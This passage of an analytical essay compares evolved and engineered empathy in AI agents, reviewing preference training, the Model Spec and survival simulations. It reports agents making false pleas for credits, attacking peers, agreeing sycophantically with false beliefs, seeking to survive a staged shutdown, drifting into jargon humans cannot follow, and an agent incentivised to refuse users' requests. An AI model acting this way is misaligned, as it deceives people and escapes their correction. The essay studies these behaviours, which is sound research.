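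Byrnes had made this objection, also using chocolate, in the comments on Millidge's post. Adults do feel empathy, so Byrnes infers that some evolved mechanism protects it, perhaps by detecting when a feeling comes from imagining someone else and stopping learning from correcting it. Millidge replied that people do lose some empathy through repeated exposure. Where empathy survives, other mechanisms may use the signal before learning erases it, turning it into shared joy for a friend or gloating over an enemy. Millidge conceded that strong optimisation would probably remove the raw effect, but thought designers could still build on it. Some researchers now train models to have this kind of overlap between self and other, so the result is engineered.

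In reply to Byrnes's essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit proposed a different way empathy could arise. He argued that other people are the most important part of a person's surroundings and very hard to predict. The most efficient way to predict them is to simulate them with one's own brain, the only human brain available. The simulation activates some of the machinery behind one's own feelings and goals, and so produces similar feelings. Kulveit added that humans may have a dedicated system for learning by imitation, which would also mirror other people's states.

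Byrnes accepts that people simulate each other by default but denies that this makes them care. Someone who sees another person punched but doesn't care about them might briefly think of their own pain, notice that nothing hurts, and carry on. Another commenter pointed out that a player who turns a losing game around can accurately imagine the opponent's dismay and enjoy it. Simulation would be more likely to lead to concern if an agent had to share others' feelings to predict them, but the player's enjoyment suggests that people don't have to.

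Some spillover could survive because it does little harm. Byrnes still winces when he sees someone punched in the stomach, and suggests that the brain corrects such false alarms only weakly because tensing up needlessly is far less harmful than failing to tense before a real blow. This reflex is a kind of affective empathy. Giving away scarce coins is a much more harmful mistake, so learning should correct it sooner.

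Byrnes's argument about what learning leaves behind is more convincing than Millidge's, and Millidge's concession narrows the gap between them. Selection may still build on spillover. André and Nolfi's robots never evolved reciprocity, partly because the intermediate behaviors did badly. Agents that already reacted slightly to each other's trouble would need to change less, and selection could strengthen that reaction wherever helping was advantageous. Concern would then be a product of selection, with only the initial reaction arising as a by-product.

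### An agent that can die

Vulnerability can also make an agent better at getting help for itself. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built a simulated agent whose health starts at 350 and only declines. The agent becomes more fragile as it weakens, and it dies permanently when its health reaches zero. Scripted partners bring it requests, and it can answer while appealing to its vulnerability, answer while proposing an exchange, refuse while appealing to its vulnerability, or refuse silently. Unless the agent stays silent, the partner then decides whether to shield it from ageing damage during that encounter.

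In some simulated societies, partners who asked politely tended to protect an agent that appealed to its vulnerability, while those who asked briskly preferred an exchange. In others, the reverse was true. The agent learned which approach worked from up to 60 encounters. Afterwards it chose the more effective approach in 69 percent of its answers, compared with 48 percent for a version that ignored how partners spoke and who they were. This prolonged its life by about one and a half encounters, or 5 to 6 percent. It also learned to treat an unusual partner differently from others who spoke the same way.

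This is contextual sensitivity in an agent with its survival at stake, but it involves no empathy. The agent ranks its actions by their effect on its own expected remaining life, and its partners have no welfare for it to consider. Chen and Chen leave synthetic empathy to future work. The agent's sensitivity didn't come from its mortality. When Chen and Chen restored its health after every encounter and scored it on the protection it obtained, it still used what it had learned about its partners.

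Survival pressure could also give such an agent an incentive to refuse its users' requests. Answering a request damages its health seven times as much as refusing and pleading for protection. If users protected it either way, it would live longest by pleading and never answering.

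## How does engineered prosocial behaviour differ?

Developers decide how a model should treat people, train it towards that, and retrain it when it falls short, whereas selection has no such target. This makes engineered behaviour easier to specify and correct, but it doesn't follow that evolved empathy would be real and engineered empathy fake.

### What pretraining supplies

Much of a language model's social skill probably comes from pretraining. Keeping track of who knows what, who is hurt and what a friend would say helps it predict the next line of a condolence letter or a family quarrel. The training text also contains plenty of cruelty and indifference, and a pretrained model can write those too. Given a widow's message about her husband's death, it may comfort her, carry on writing in her voice, or mock her the way some forum posts would. Fine-tuning makes one of these continuations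 the default.

Fine-tuning for warmth takes little data, which suggests that models already have the skill. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made five chatbots warmer with only 1,617 conversations, and most of the change came in the first two passes through the data. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that instructing two models to be warm, without changing their weights, raised their scores on CounselBench, where another model grades the empathy of replies to people seeking counselling.

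Both studies started from models that companies had already fine-tuned as assistants. Their results show that a little extra training can bring out warmth, but not how much of the underlying skill came from pretraining and how much from the companies' fine-tuning. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give the same tests to a model that had only been pretrained.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is another way to study this question. A researcher runs a model on many stories about frightened characters and many about calm ones, records the internal activations (the numbers the network computes along the way), and subtracts the calm average from the frightened one. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that represents fear. To test whether the model uses this direction, the researcher adds it to the activations while the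 model writes. If the model does use it, the text should become more fearful. Researchers have found similar directions for several emotions.

A direction for fear in a model's activations is evidence that the model has the concept of fear, which it needs to predict stories. The direction may be active whenever anyone in the text is afraid, so it is mainly relevant to cognitive empathy. Evidence of affective empathy would be harder to get, because researchers would have to find internal states that track how well things are going for the model itself, and then show that a user's distress makes those states worse.

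### Training on what people prefer

The best-known method of fine-tuning for considerate behaviour uses human preferences. Suppose the widow asks how to claim her husband's pension. The model writes two answers, one that lists the forms and one that offers condolences and then lists the forms. A human rater picks the second. After many thousands of such choices, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that

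probability that people prefer B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If B scores one point higher than A, the reward model is predicting that about 73 percent of raters would choose B. The developers then adjust the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. A parameter β sets the size of the penalty. With perfect optimisation, the new probability of each answer would be

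new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the starting model gives the bare list 90 percent of the time and the kinder answer 10 percent, and the kinder answer scores two points higher. Training raises the kinder answer to about 45 percent with β at 1 and to 86 percent with β at 0.5. An answer the starting model would never write stays at zero, so it makes sense to describe this kind of fine-tuning as selecting and strengthening what pretraining supplied.

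The score measures raters' approval, not the widow's welfare. If raters like a soothing answer that names the wrong form, the model learns to write answers like it.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down the behaviour they want. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for its Claude models, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices replace many of the human ratings in the procedure above. In character training, the written document describes a personality, and developers train the model on conversations in which it behaves that way.

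OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In February 2025 its default style was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*. The version of October 29, 2026 drops most of the guidance on style and starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

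The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on using context. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces one of its examples, in which a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The allergy could matter a great deal, but adding the note without asking would give the restaurant private medical information. In another example, from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use the person's earlier remark about wanting predictable hours if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it.

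This is a fairly detailed treatment of contextual sensitivity, but OpenAI is much more cautious about empathic concern. The new version drops "love humanity" and kindness. Thezvi regrets this and objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. A model that acted on its own idea of people's good might override what they had asked for. The forum author would presumably see the missing concern as a defect, but OpenAI left it out deliberately. Developers disagree about this; according to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

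### Bringing self and other closer

A more experimental method works on the model's internal representations. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern, for instance "You want to keep the key safe" and "Maria wants to keep the key safe". They run the model on both, measure how far apart its activations are, and adjust the weights to reduce

distance between self and other activations + λ × loss of ordinary ability

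The second term stops the model from achieving overlap by becoming useless, and λ sets the weight of that term. The hope is that a model that represents another's interests much as it represents its own will treat both alike and, in particular, be less likely to deceive.

Overlap training deliberately produces the spillover Millidge describes, and a version of Byrnes's objection to Millidge applies to it. A useful model has to know that the user has the allergy and it doesn't, so ordinary training will separate the representations of self and other that overlap training makes similar. The overlap also has no built-in direction, so it could lead a model to attribute its own aims to Maria instead of taking on hers. And if nothing is good or bad for the model, representing Maria's situation like its own gives it no reason to help her. Yoshida and Man's agents had a drive that a partner's hunger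 could raise, but a language model may have no comparable state.

### What do empathy tests show?

*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested eleven language models with tests that psychologists use on people. Three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got full marks on a set of short stories about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the best human group in the comparison was a sample of British eight-year-olds. On a test of which emotion a situation is likely to cause, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and Australian psychology students averaged 0.71. On a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes, GPT-4o did about as well as master's students, but Gemini recognised happiness only 6 percent of the time.

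The order reversed on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which Williams and Rosman used to measure affective empathy. Psychology students averaged about 44.6, while GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 12.5, Gemini 12, and five of the other models 0.

These scores are hard to interpret. The questionnaire has sixteen statements about oneself, each scored from 0 to 4, and the half that describe indifference are scored in reverse. A respondent that answered "never" to every statement, as a machine without feelings might, would score 32. A genuine score of 0 would require the most callous answer to all sixteen. It seems more likely that several models said they had no feelings, or gave no usable answer, and so received no points.

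Even with perfect scoring, a questionnaire shows only how a model describes itself. Psychologists accept self-reports from people because people have some access to their own feelings and their answers can be checked against their behaviour. A model's self-description depends on the text it learned from and on what its developers taught it to say about being an AI. They could fine-tune it to claim tender feelings and raise its score to 60 without changing how it treats anyone, so we can conclude little from the low affective scores. The story tests are fairly good evidence of cognitive empathy, because a model that works out what a character believes has shown the skill itself, though some of the stories may have been in the training text.

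A better test would observe how a model behaves in a task where relieving another's distress means giving up something it is otherwise trying to get, and where it can also stop receiving news of the distress. An agent with only personal distress would choose to stop receiving the news.

### The price of warmth

Fine-tuning a model for warmth can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested this on five models. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary chatbot answers in the voice of a close and supportive friend, told it to keep every fact, and fine-tuned the models on the result. They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between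 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the task, and the warm models were wrong more often.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, but 7.4 is the average from the statistical analysis. In one example, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

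This is a failure of contextual sensitivity as well as accuracy. A sad person who is wrong about a medicine needs the correction more than most, and the warm models were least likely to give it in such cases.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth was the cause by fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except for one small model whose general knowledge declined. The team suggests that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing, so a model that learns more of one also learns the other. If so, agreeing with mistakes is a by-product of training for warmth, like the tame foxes' skill at reading gestures.

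Shi and colleagues dispute the cause. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times its original size and added the control they thought was missing, which was fine-tuning on the original answers with no change of tone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before training, after neutral training and after warm training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
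| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 39 / 25 / 41 | 83 / 84 / 80 | 82 / 55 / 59 |

Neutral training did about as much damage as warm training, and sometimes more. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

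That warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. In the newer study, neutral training cut DeepSeek's mathematics score from 82 to 55, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost almost nothing in mathematics. The newer training evidently did more damage to the model's abilities, which could hide a modest effect of warmth. The newer study is also a poor test of whether warmth makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's views. Its Llama model gave non-sycophantic answers only 3.7 percent of the time before any extra training, so it had almost no room to get worse.

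Both studies support the view that the harmful side effects of warmth training depend on how developers build the training data. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 training examples from subjects like those in the tests, with a direct tone for mathematics, a professional one for medicine, and a warm one for emotional support. Examples of users pressing a mistaken view got firm replies. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7 to 9.6 percent, its mathematics held up, and its answers became safer, but its coding got worse. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into harmful answers. They reduced the problem by rewriting the users in the training data as disagreeable people whom the assistant calms down while staying warm.

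In these cases, developers decided in advance which tone suits which situation, so the system's sensitivity is only as good as their categories. A student crying over a mathematics problem, for example, could fit both emotional support and tutoring, and the categories may not settle which tone to use.

### Who can inspect and correct the trait?

Somebody explicitly sets the target for an engineered trait. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, developers direct their applications within it, and users direct the work within those limits. In an evolved society, nobody has to define a considerate agent. The target is whatever behaviour helps agents survive, and the designers may not know what that is until they see which agents survive.

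A written target also gives people a standard to measure behaviour against. OpenAI scores its models on how well they comply with the Spec, and its later GPT-5 models reached the mid-to-high 80s. The company admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the October version. An evolved trait has no such document, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour, as Taylor-Davies and colleagues did when they measured how selectively parents fed their own young. Evolution doesn't itself make a network easier or harder to inspect, and small evolved networks are much simpler to examine than a language model.

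Evolved and engineered traits can be stored in different parts of an agent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' agents inherited only weights, whereas *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that builds its prompts and manages its memory. Engineers can put tact in either part and can sometimes remove it cleanly, but a trait that evolved over thousands of generations has no separate set of weights to remove. For their four open models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights and left the original ones unchanged, so removing the additions would restore the original model.

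The difference matters most when developers need to correct a behaviour. If a trained model flatters its users, developers can change the data and train it again, and the new version stays corrected until they retrain it. They could also retrain a flattering agent in an evolved society, but if flattery earns more coins, uncorrected agents will outcompete it. To make the correction last, the designers would have to change which behaviours earn coins.

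Engineered warmth and evolved concern can both fail without anyone noticing. Engineered warmth fails where developers trained for the wrong target or the model also learned something unintended from the training data. Evolved concern doesn't extend to anyone whose welfare never affected the agent's survival, and an experimenter who tests only how agents treat their own partners won't see this.

### How sharp is the contrast?

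User choice and preference training both make the answers people like more common, regardless of why the agent gave them. In preference training, if most raters choose a kind answer over a curt one, a developer adjusts the model to write more answers like it. On the forum author's platform, the curt agent runs out of coins and people clone the kind one. If raters can't tell concern from a good imitation, users probably can't either.

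The designers of an evolved society also do a lot of engineering, since they choose what agents can do and what keeps them alive. A designer who kept adjusting these rules until the agents were kind would be training them, but more slowly.

Two differences remain. A rater usually judges an answer within minutes, while a user lives with the consequences. The widow finds out a month later that she sent the wrong form, and can take her money elsewhere. If users can trace a bad result back to the agent that caused it, their choices could therefore reward correct answers rather than the plausible-sounding ones that ratings reward.

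The other difference, which favours engineering, is that developers can insist on conduct that doesn't win customers. Under the October Model Spec, for example, a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get balanced political coverage unless they ask for something else. An agent that survives on user payments has no reason to provide balanced coverage if slanted coverage earns more. Preference training is already close to user choice, so the sharp contrast is between user choice and training on written principles.

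### Would evolved empathy be more genuine?

The forum author's claim that evolved agents would be genuinely empathic, while trained ones only simulate it, depends on what "genuine" means.

The origin of empathy doesn't determine whether it is genuine. Belyaev's breeders set out to make foxes friendly, and the tame foxes aren't pretending. Parents spend years teaching children to notice when they have hurt someone, and we don't usually think the resulting remorse is fake. An evolved disposition can also be deceptive. In the trust game, the mimic that blushes and keeps the money is as much a product of selection as the honest trustee.

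A more useful meaning is that empathy is genuine if the other's welfare motivates the agent. An experimenter can test for this without knowing the agent's history, and the results so far don't fit the forum author's division. Yoshida and Man wrote the coupling into their agents by hand, and a partner's hunger did count as a loss to those agents. The foraging robots of Mitri and colleagues evolved from random weights, and most of them came to hide the food.

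"Genuine" may also mean that the agent feels something, which neither method can establish. Selection cannot favour agents that feel over agents that behave the same way without feeling, just as it cannot favour one motive over another when the behaviour is the same. Even if evolution produced feeling in animals, that supports the same conclusion about a program only if the program also has whatever evolution relied on in animals, such as a living body to regulate.

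The forum author has a point about evidence. When a language model writes that it is sorry for someone's loss, this is very weak evidence of empathy, because its training text contains many people saying the same thing. Help from an agent that began as random numbers can't be imitation, so it is easier to interpret, though that doesn't make it more real.

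## What do language-model agents do when survival is at stake?

Language-model agents that can starve sometimes share food and sometimes kill for it, depending largely on the model and on how the experimenter words the situation. Researchers have not yet shown that survival pressure gives such agents concern for others that their models lacked at the start.

In several of these experiments, agents can die but have no social trait to pass on, so the results show only how existing models react to danger. In others, agents inherit written dispositions or advice, which selection can act on. None of the experiments changes a model's weights.

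### Killing and sharing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight commercial language models as agents on a 30-by-30 grid. They based the setup on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by stepping onto a food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could also use 150 units to reproduce, give energy to nearby agents, or kill one of them and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents all these rules, including that they would die without energy, but did not tell them to survive.

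When food was available, agents reproduced without being asked, and some shared. In 1,000-step runs, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less, and GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce but shared little.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift. For the last two columns, they added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

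| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and many of the smaller differences in the table are differences of only one trial.

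An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, and immediately killing its neighbour would give it about 20 more. Sharing could not save anyone, because it only moved energy between two agents that started with equal amounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts are therefore evidence of generosity, but only weak evidence that it noticed the other agent's need.

One agent wrote "Apologies, but I need energy to survive" and announced that it was attacking. The apology suggests that the agent could work out how the attack would look to its victim, which is a little cognitive empathy, but it attacked anyway.

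Adding the sentence about a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from five in six to one in six. Masumori and Ikegami infer that the model's usual aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappears when the prompt presents the situation as a game. But the sentence didn't change the energy rules or the agent's chances of survival. The result fits at least as well with a model that continues whatever kind of story its instructions suggest, and stories about starvation often contain violence.

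Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to training. They argue that human writing about decisions and resources is full of survival reasoning, which models absorb as they learn to predict the text. If they are right, the danger of starving brought out attacks and gifts that the models had already learned. Developers had also fine-tuned all eight models, so Haiku's generosity may come from its training as an assistant, and the experiment can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of human text.

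They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive. Their results offer little support for this, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the scarcity test, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro under the ordinary instructions.

In another test, researchers told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it led through poison that would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. Haiku was the model most willing to give its energy away, yet it usually avoided the deadly route. So an agent can be generous to its neighbours and still protect itself, and measuring only one of these behaviours reveals little about the other.

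Agents reproduced in this simulation, but Masumori and Ikegami describe no social trait that passed from parent to child. Without such inheritance, survival pressure could not select for generosity, because a generous agent's offspring would have had no particular reason to be generous.

Still, Masumori and Ikegami propose what they call ecological and self-organising alignment, which is close to the forum author's user-choice route. Agents that fit a society's values would get resources and support, and so last longer, without developers having to keep revising their rules. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no society decided which agents got resources.

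### Towns that have to earn their energy

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI-agent company Emergence AI, came closer to such a society in *Emergence World*. They built five simulated towns of ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

The economy resembles that of I-Coin. Each agent's energy level fell constantly, and the agent died if the level reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent began with three. To earn more, agents presented their recent achievements to one another and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also give credits away or steal them. At the town hall, a 70 percent majority could change the rules, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

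The towns had the same rules and the same ten roles but turned out very differently. The results below come from Emergence AI's online write-up, *EMERGENCE WORLD* (May 2026). The crimes counted are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |
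| Grok | 0 | 183 | Everyone dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Agents failed to do what survival required and died within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crime levelled off when seven agents had died |

The Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns matter most for the hypothesis. Gemini's agents robbed, punched and set fires for 15 days and all survived, while GPT-5-mini's were nearly harmless and all died. Selection can favour considerate agents only if inconsiderate ones die sooner or leave fewer copies, and the simulation's rules did not guarantee that. If the company had restarted the simulation with copies of the surviving agents, Gemini's would have been copied along with Claude's.

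The instructions also encouraged some of the crime. Every agent had to keep up its "influence", and the listed ways to do so included punching and intimidating others, though the instructions also described physical violence as criminal. The conflict mediator had orders to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist was to take what it could. Because all the towns received the same instructions, the instructions can't explain why Claude's and Gemini's agents behaved so differently. But they make total crime a poor guide to what agents would do under scarcity alone.

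### Pleas from agents with money

Claude's agents committed no crimes, but their town had more confirmed deceptions than any other. In the usual deception, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left, would soon shut down, and needed one credit from each of them. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag suspicious messages, then checked the flags against the record of credits. In 18 cases in the Claude town, the agent asking for help still had credits to spend. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five cases, so the 18 cases come from about six episodes at most.

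A false plea for help works only if others respond to distress, so an agent that makes one is exploiting its neighbours' concern, or at least their habit of helping. This is the same problem as the mimic in the trust game, but with need imitated instead of guilt. A town that deletes penniless agents gives them a strong reason to make false pleas and gives the others a reason to check before they give. Such checking would be useful contextual sensitivity, but Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents learned to do it.

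They did count voluntary gifts of credits. Agents gave away an average of 0.81 credits a day in the Claude town, 1.40 in the Gemini town and 4.44 in the mixed one. Despite having the most giving, the mixed town lost seven of its ten agents. The averages don't show whether the credits went to friends, to allies before a vote, or to agents about to run out.

In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Lovely laid 47 bricks for a monument to agents that had died. This looks like concern, but the experimenters had made Lovely the community anchor and told it to preserve the town's history and create rituals, so the monument was close to what they had asked for.

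### Does bad company corrupt an agent?

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The paper reports that only one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town broke the rules. Lovely committed no crimes, and Kade committed three in 4,122 actions. A Gemini agent called Flora had been setting fire to buildings for days and had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This looks more like angry retaliation against Flora than the gradual adoption of a local custom. Nobody had burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't know whether it would have retaliated there too.

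Grok's agents changed much more, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town but 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. That is plausible because violence in the Grok town spread by retaliation, and agents would have fewer fights to continue if fewer neighbours hit back. Within an hour and a half of the first punch, agents in the Grok town had moved on to threats and theft. However, only three Grok agents lived in the mixed town, and their particular roles may explain part of the difference.

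Both cases are evidence of contextual sensitivity, in the sense that the same model treated others differently depending on how they behaved. Neither requires concern for another agent's welfare. Selection during the experiment can't have produced this sensitivity, because each agent used the same fixed model throughout.

No town ever gained an agent, so deaths could only reduce the original ten. The survivors in the mixed town tried to create a new agent, and Kade and Lovely wrote it a welcome letter, but it never appeared. Both Claude agents appear to have been among the last three there, so if survivors had left copies, Claude's share of the town might well have grown. The copies would then have spread conduct that Anthropic had trained into its model. Selection among commercial models can change how common a trained disposition is, and people could easily mistake the result for evolved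 kindness.

The company ran each configuration several times and reports one representative run of each. It says the general course of events was consistent between runs, though the numbers varied, and the paper warns against reading the results as a ranking of models. For the mixed town, the web account gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It ends its web account by arguing that future autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software with mathematically proven limits on what an agent can do, but the experiment did not compare towns with and without one.

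### Staged crises

In September 2026 the company released a sequel, Emergence World 2, which lasted 16 days and used newer models. Seven towns each ran on a single model, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and an eighth ran on a mixture (La Nación, *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, 2026). This time the researchers staged emergencies, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns (Barkley, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, 2026). In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

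The Grok town died out on the fourth day, as its predecessor had. The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* attributes this to agents running out of energy after they failed to cooperate. Because two towns running different versions of Grok died out early, the first extinction is less likely to have been a fluke. The extinctions also illustrate how little agents learn from danger alone. The Grok town faced the harshest survival pressure of all, but it could not adapt through selection because no agents survived to pass anything on to a later generation.

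The researchers also told agents, falsely, that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down their world. Barkley reports that agents expecting a shutdown looked for ways to survive deletion. The published accounts don't mention any agent becoming more considerate because of the threat.

The agents also developed their own jargon. La Nación reports that researchers eventually found about 55 percent of messages in the Gemini town unintelligible, about half in the GPT town, and more than 40 percent in the Claude town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, the figure almost always stayed below 5 percent. A private vocabulary may well help agents understand each other. But the forum author promised empathy towards humans, and these agents became harder for humans to follow. They had no users to please, so they gained nothing by being clear to people. Pressure to get on with other agents can evidently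 produce habits that make an agent worse at dealing with people.

### When offspring inherit a moral type

An experiment can test whether selection favours concern for others only if agents can pass that concern to their offspring. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025; ACL 2026) simulated a hunter-gatherer society in which they could. Each agent was a language model with health points that fell over time. It could gather plants safely for a small gain or hunt animals for a larger gain at the risk of injury, and hunting went better in groups. Agents could also talk, fight, rob each other or give each other health points.

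The researchers wrote a moral disposition into each agent's instructions. *Universal* agents care for everyone. *Reciprocal* agents care for those who show similar concern for others. *Kin-focused* agents care for their relatives and treat everyone else as a means to an end. *Selfish* agents care only about themselves, and they reproduce but give their offspring nothing afterwards. Children inherited their parent's type without mutation, and all agents ran on the same unchanging model, GPT-5-mini.

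Every run began with two agents of each type. In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, agents had two rounds of talking and giving before each action, and they could see each other's types. Zhou and colleagues then made food scarce, allowed only one round, or hid the types. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

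| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Overall, universal agents survived most often and selfish ones least. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation and mutual help drive survival. In the baseline setting, however, kin-focused agents did best. Universal agents helped them on hunts, while they spent their own surplus on their families. Once a family was large enough, it could look after itself. Kin-focused agents also did best when the team repeated this setting with two other language models, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

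Kin-focused agents lost that advantage when food was scarce. They survived in six of eight baseline runs but in none of the four scarce ones. If chance alone had decided which six of the twelve runs they survived in, they would have failed in all four scarce runs only about 3 percent of the time. Agents short of food became cautious and avoided uncooperative types, which favoured those who helped other helpers. Selfish agents sometimes attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them and was only a rival. These results give some support to the idea that empathy can arise from scarcity, because hardship favoured care beyond the family, though that care went mainly to agents that returned it.

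Selfish agents failed partly because of how Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness. Newborns had so little health that they usually needed food from a parent, and selfish parents did not provide any. An agent that fed its young and exploited everyone else would have counted as kin-focused. The result about selfishness therefore shows, in large part, that a lineage does badly when parents don't feed their young.

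Chance could also have had a large effect on the outcome. Each type had two founders, so a couple of bad hunts could wipe it out, and there was no mutation to bring it back.

### The cost of judging others

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that judging whom to trust takes time and can go wrong. A reciprocal agent that mistakes a helper for a cheat loses a good partner, and may lose others because it looks unfriendly itself. A universal agent doesn't have to judge anyone, and nobody can misread its behaviour, so it quickly gets a good reputation. On this account, universal morality should do best when judging is hardest.

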